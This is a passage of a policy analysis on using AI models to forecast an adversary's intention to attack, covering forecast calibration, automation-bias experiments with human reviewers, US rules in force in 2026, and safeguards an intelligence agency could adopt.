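Comparing a model with a human forecaster also requires attacks to test them on. Suppose one forecaster gives warning of 90% of attacks and another of 60%, and both are tested on the same three attacks. The weaker forecaster would catch at least as many as the better one about a third of the time. So the shortage of cases that prevents anyone from certifying a model also makes it hard to show that the model is better than a person at warning of attacks, the task that matters most.

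Testing forecasters one at a time can also miss the risk of shared errors. Ten analysts will make partly different mistakes, but if they all start consulting the same model, they may begin to make the same ones. Buying models from several companies only partly solves this, because different models' errors are correlated too. A model could therefore outperform each analyst and still make it more likely that the whole agency is wrong at once.

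These difficulties are reasons to test models more rigorously and to use them first for decisions that are easy to reverse. The strict argument still fails, because following it would leave B relying on human estimates that have passed no better test.

### Exclusion, advice or automatic action

No one prominent seems to argue for excluding models entirely from judgements of intention. Critics of military AI usually ask for narrower limits. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for human verification of lethal actions, after-action reports on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. An officer could follow all of these rules and still approve a strike because a model had wrongly estimated that the enemy was about to attack.

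Exclusion would also be hard to enforce. An agency could ban models from estimating the chance of war and still use them to translate intercepts and to select and summarise important reports. The models' choices in these tasks affect what an analyst concludes, and nobody could score them because they contain no probability.

A more common position is that models and analysts should give advice and keep a record of its accuracy. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Confidence, Interoperability, and the Limits of U.S. Decision Systems* comes close to this, arguing that reliability can approach 90% on "bounded questions" if forecasters state their assumptions, receive continuous feedback and are accountable for accuracy. This seems plausible for questions like whether A's exercise will end on schedule. It is less clear how anyone would build such a record on whether A's leader has decided on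 war. A 90% target is also a weak test for rare events, since always answering "no attack" would meet it.

Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, also prefers oversight and training to excluding models. Schneider runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and considers people's overconfidence in new technology more dangerous than the technology itself.

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), of the US Army War College, sees the US military already moving towards a "predict-act" model, in which a machine acts without waiting for human judgement once its confidence passes a preset threshold. White would have commanders require near-certainty in a "gray-zone" crisis, where hostile acts stop short of open war, and accept less in fast defensive operations. The system would stop automatically when something looked wrong and default to restraint when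 uncertain. These limits are meant to contain the risks of the shift, including deception and two automated systems provoking each other.

White's examples of systems that already work this way include Phalanx and Iron Dome, which predict where an incoming missile or shell will be a few seconds later. Physics constrains these predictions, and engineers can check them by firing hundreds of test rounds. A threshold for an opponent's intentions has neither kind of support. By the rule of thumb for rare events, showing that fewer than 1% of forecasts above a 99% threshold are wrong would take about 300 such forecasts, all of them correct. Forecasts above such a threshold may also be badly overconfident, as Claude Opus 4.5's highest-probability forecasts were in Nel's test.

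White's threshold also depends on how unclear the crisis is, while the cost-loss rule bases the threshold on the action. It makes sense for B to require near-certainty before striking A, but if B required the same before dispersing aircraft, it would lose a precaution with little downside in the uncertain cases when that precaution is most useful.

### Whether a human reviewer corrects the model

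Most proposals rely on a person who can overrule the model, but psychologists have found two ways this can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when there is evidence that it is better. Both have contributed to military disasters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system's errors in identifying aircraft, and crews' habit of accepting its automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that in 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

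Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In most of these, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" offered an identification after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then change that answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

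The people least familiar with AI changed their answers after receiving its advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. A little knowledge of AI apparently made people more willing to follow it, which is a concern for officials who have had only one briefing on AI. But the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

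Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were also young and had attended university. Their main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
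| Changed to a wrong answer after AI advice, as reported | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested (AI or human) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing (AI or human) | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures in the top row seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so the row below better measures how often bad advice misled people. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. That is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice, and the experiment can't show that their training caused the difference.

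Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

Less encouragingly, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often after hearing that an adviser had been "extensively" tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sensible response to evidence of reliability, and outside the laboratory it often would be. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People could place the same extra trust in a model's estimate of A's intentions even if it had passed extensive tests only on share prices and football.

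An aircraft identification is also much easier to check than an estimate of intentions. The cadets could look at the wing again, but a minister who reads that an attack is 70% likely has no guide to compare it with. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. These errors may be the worse kind of automation bias for a government worried about surprise attack.

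*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice miscalibration. In the study, 126 people identified cities from photographs, with three choices each time. An AI then gave an answer and a percentage confidence, and participants could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the last.

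| | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of following wrong advice | 28% | 41% |
| Improvement in accuracy from using the AI | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people advised by the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. Its advice still improved their answers, but much less than a calibrated AI's would have.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident and told participants after each practice task whether it had been right. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, so their overall results did not significantly improve. The warning made people trust the AI's answers less, even though only its confidence percentages were wrong. An agency would probably do better to correct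 a model's probabilities before showing them to a minister than to show the originals with a warning, though this is an inference from a task with no secrets, opponents or serious consequences.

Warnings may be even less effective when people badly want a way out. In wargames that Schneider describes, players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear, but they "wished away the uncertainty" and used it. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so. These players misjudged a weapon rather than a forecast, but a leader with no good options might treat a convenient estimate the same way.

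### The rules in force in December 2026

The main American rule on AI in intelligence and defence is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires agencies to test and evaluate their AI and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including conditions outside those intended. An agency could reasonably count calibration as part of performance, in which case its models would have to stay calibrated under distribution shift. But the public text never mentions calibration, so it does not oblige agencies to measure it. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods by early October and for a classified annex, either of which could be more specific.

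Another of its aims is to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". This conflicts with building a record of accuracy, because a record applies to only one version of a model. If an agency replaces its model every few months, the forecasts that have had time to resolve will mostly come from models it no longer uses.

The memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons either. It rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and the accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because an estimate of an enemy's intentions informs a decision without making it. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying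 out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy applies more clearly to carrying out an order than to the judgement behind it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing under realistic conditions and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not obviously apply to a model used to advise a president that A will probably attack, because such a model is not a weapon system. Trump's memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, so the wording may have changed. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

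Congress has considered going further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would require testing against "adaptive adversaries" and a central record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would probably not cover a president who ordered a launch because of a model's estimate, since the president would still have made the decision. The testing would fall to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. As of mid-October, the draft had passed only in committee, and the full House had approved its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

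The American and British standards for intelligence analysts regulate how analysts express probability and confidence, which is different from checking their probabilities against outcomes. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that it urges states to train staff to understand their systems' capabilities and limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and the experiments suggest that training may help people resist bad advice without enabling them to detect a miscalibrated probability.

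### Seven requirements an agency could impose

An agency that wanted stronger evidence could set several requirements of its own. Some come from published proposals or from practice in forecasting tournaments, and others are inferences from the evidence on calibration.

The tournaments routinely record forecasts before outcomes are known, and the feedback and accountability that The Cipher Brief calls for depend on this practice. A log of these forecasts should contain the exact question, the time, the model version and every answer, because an analyst could otherwise ask five times and file the most convenient answer. It should also note what the government did next. Such a log would expose gross overconfidence and keep bad forecasts on record. It would not show whether a 1% risk was really 0.1%, or whether an attack did not happen because the warning worked.

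Public rankings mix conflict questions with other subjects, which suggests that conflict questions should be scored separately. A separate score would catch a model whose good average comes from economics and sport. It should distinguish new wars from continuing ones, since Mueller and Rauh found that a model can score well overall without being able to predict new wars. The main obstacle is the small number of conflict questions. If the gap between two forecasters' squared errors typically varies by about 0.15 from question to question, measuring their average gap to within 0.02 takes more than 200 conflict questions. A separate score would also miss any weakness that appears only when an opponent is trying to deceive the model.

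Another inference is that an agency should not report a smaller risk than a model's record can support. Suppose a model has given 150 comparable events a probability below 1%, and none of them happened. By a rule of thumb for rare events, that record shows only that such events happen less than about 2% of the time, so if the model estimates 0.1%, the agency should report "below 2%". A minister could then see that the risk might still be high enough to justify dispersing aircraft. This limit would guard against false reassurance, but it would fail if the present crisis were riskier than the 150 cases, and officials might learn to ignore it if it never changed.

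Machine learning researchers have long studied abstention, in which a model gives no answer when a case is too unfamiliar. White's proposal for filters that detect anomalies is similar. An agency might withhold the model's estimate whenever A's deployment is several times larger than any in the training data. That would catch obvious novelty, but it would miss a new kind of crisis that looks like an old one. It would also leave the government without the model's help in some of its most dangerous moments, and A might be able to trigger the filter deliberately by doing something unusual. The display should show clearly that there is no estimate, because officials could mistake a missing estimate for a sign of safety.

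White and the Senate committee both propose testing systems against active deception. For an intention estimate, testers could take a past crisis, add a convincing false report or remove evidence of real preparations, and measure how far the probability moves. They would need to disguise well-known crises, because their outcomes may be in a language model's training data. The test would identify a model that relies on a single source or counts repeats of the same news story as separate evidence. But a model that ignored all new evidence would also pass, so the test must include evidence of real preparations that should raise the estimate. The test can't cover deceptions that A's planners think of but B's testers don't.

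Metaculus already compares models with human teams, and Good Judgment has argued for using stronger human teams as the standard for comparison. An agency could go further by giving the same questions and secret reporting to analysts alone, to the model alone, and to analysts who can consult the model. The last group matters most because it resembles how a government would use the system. The comparison is needed because Li, Yang and colleagues found that the benefit people gained from an AI depended on its stated confidence, even though its accuracy never changed. It would reveal whether a model that is good by itself makes analysts worse, though it would miss errors that all the groups share. The analysts working alone would also have to avoid AI entirely, which is becoming difficult to arrange.

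The recommendation to show base rates is inferred from how badly people interpret alarms for rare events. A minister would see, beside the model's 60%, how often attacks followed in several defensible reference classes. If one of those rates is 0.1%, a 60% estimate implies that the new evidence is about 1,500 times as likely before an attack as otherwise. The minister can then ask what that evidence is. This comparison would catch a model that was trained on data with too many wars and never corrected for it, and would give a reviewer something to question. Low base rates could also encourage complacency, as Egypt's earlier harmless mobilisations did in Israel in 1973, so the display should include reference classes that make an attack look likely as well as ones that make it look unlikely.
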